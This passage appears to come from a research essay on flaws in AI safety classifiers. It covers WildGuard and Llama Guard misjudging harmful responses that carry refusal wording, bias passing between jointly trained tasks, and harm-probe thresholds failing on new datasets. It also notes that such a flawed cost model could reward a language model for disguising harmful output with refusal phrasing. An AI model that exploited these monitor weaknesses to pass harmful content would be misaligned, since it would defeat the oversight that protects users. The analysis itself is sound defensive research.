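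Feng and colleagues trace the mistake to the training data. Developers often get safe responses from models that refuse harmful requests and harmful responses from models that comply. Joint training seemed to help WildGuard judge responses, but all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts in its training data are labelled harmless. A model can fit those labels by learning that refusal wording means a response is harmless.

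Joint training may contribute to WildGuard's mistake, because the model learns to recognise refusals and harmful responses together, which makes its features for refusals readily available when it judges harm. Feng and colleagues didn't test this, but some of their results suggest that joint training isn't necessary for the mistake. Llama Guard 3 makes it too, although it has no output for refusals. Five of the models also classify whether a response is a refusal. Depending on the model, only 19% to 66% of their changed harm verdicts came with a changed refusal verdict. In the other cases, the wording made the response look harmless without getting it classified as a refusal.

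They also switched off a small set of attention heads and neurons in seven models. On one test, the average share of harmful responses that refusal wording could disguise fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, while the models recognised real refusals about as well as before. So the features that cause the mistake are at least partly separate from those used to recognise refusals. Researchers could test joint training directly by training two models on the same responses, one with refusal labels and one without, and comparing how often added refusal wording changes their harm verdicts.

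A cost model with this weakness could reward a language model for adding refusal wording to a response that is still harmful. A second cost model trained on similarly constructed data might well make the same error on that response, even if it came from another developer and shared no weights with the first.

### Features and biases that pass between tasks

Joint training can lead one task to rely on features that belong to another. *Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) tested this on images that each contain two digits, with one task for the left digit and another for the right. Certain labels tended to occur together, but how often they did so differed between the training data and the new data. The shared network was slightly more accurate than single-task networks on the training images (98.7% versus 98.1%) but less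 accurate on new ones (84.6% versus 87.4%). With shared layers, the irrelevant digit's share of the influence on the network's answer, measured by gradients, rose from 26% to 33%. The corresponding share on a second, artificial dataset rose from 13% to 25%.

The same could happen to a threat head. If most of the training messages that reveal a home address also contain a threat, an address is useful evidence of a threat in those data. Training on the privacy labels gives the backbone a feature for addresses, and the threat head can then put weight on it. This is the same process as Caruana's eavesdropping, but the outcome is worse because the predictor may later classify delivery instructions as threats.

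Hu and colleagues also prove that when two tasks' labels are correlated, the best predictor for one task gives some weight to the other's features. But a network trained only on threats, using the same messages, would also learn that addresses predict threats. The proof therefore explains why a network might use addresses, but only the experiments indicate that joint training makes this more likely.

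In *FairBranch*, Roy, Koutlis and colleagues (2023) study how unfairness passes between tasks. They use the term "bias transfer" for cases where a shared model treats two groups of people less equally on some task than the single-task baseline does. On census data, the grouping method of Fifty and colleagues raised average accuracy by 6.4 percentage points over single-task models, but it also increased a measure of the gap in error rates between women and men by 0.022. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have called this positive transfer.

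*FairBranch* gives groups of similar tasks their own copies of some shared layers, and removes conflicts between the gradients of the tasks' fairness losses within each group. On the same census data, it raised accuracy by 3.2 points and left the gap unchanged. With face images, the average gap didn't grow either, but some individual tasks became less fair. The grouping method used no fairness loss, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from separating the layers.

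Roy and colleagues' data are very different from harmful text, but OpenAI's moderation model showed a similar weakness with words that might refer to race. If training on hate speech labels leads a backbone to associate a dialect with hostility, the harassment head may start to penalise that dialect too, even if the harassment labels are fair. To check for this, a developer would have to compare the shared model's false alarms with those of a single-task baseline, for each harm and each group of speakers.

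### Thresholds on new data

A predictor can keep its ability to rank texts while its threshold stops working. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained linear probes to detect harmful requests from the features of four base models, then applied each probe unchanged to two models fine-tuned from the same base, one for conversation and one to imitate a stronger model's reasoning. Fine-tuning had rotated the direction separating safe from unsafe requests by 17° to 35°, but AUC on XSTest, the prompt set used to train the probes, changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

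Changing the dataset reduced performance much more. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, but it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, another dataset. If the scores in both sets are normally distributed with the same spread, the toxic OR-Bench prompts scored about two standard deviations lower on average than the unsafe XSTest prompts. The ranking also got worse, with AUC falling from 0.88–0.93 to 0.67–0.84. But a developer who saw only an AUC of 0.84 might still have expected the threshold to catch most unsafe prompts.

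At their default threshold, the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound alarming but are harmless, compared with at most 3% of ordinary instructions. They evidently respond partly to how harmful a request sounds. A probe works on related models because they keep much of the same representation, so it may well make the same mistakes on all of them, though Tsatsos didn't measure how often the errors coincide.

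Each of these probes gives a single score, so the experiment doesn't show whether the thresholds for several harms would fail together. They might if all the heads relied on one feature for how alarming a text sounds. Every harm's estimated cost would then drop when a developer moved the predictor from blunt requests to polite ones. In a system with a separate limit for each harm, all the multipliers could fall while the true harms were increasing. But a common shift would be easier to notice and correct, because the developer could detect it with new labels for a frequent harm and use them to help reset the threshold for a rare one.
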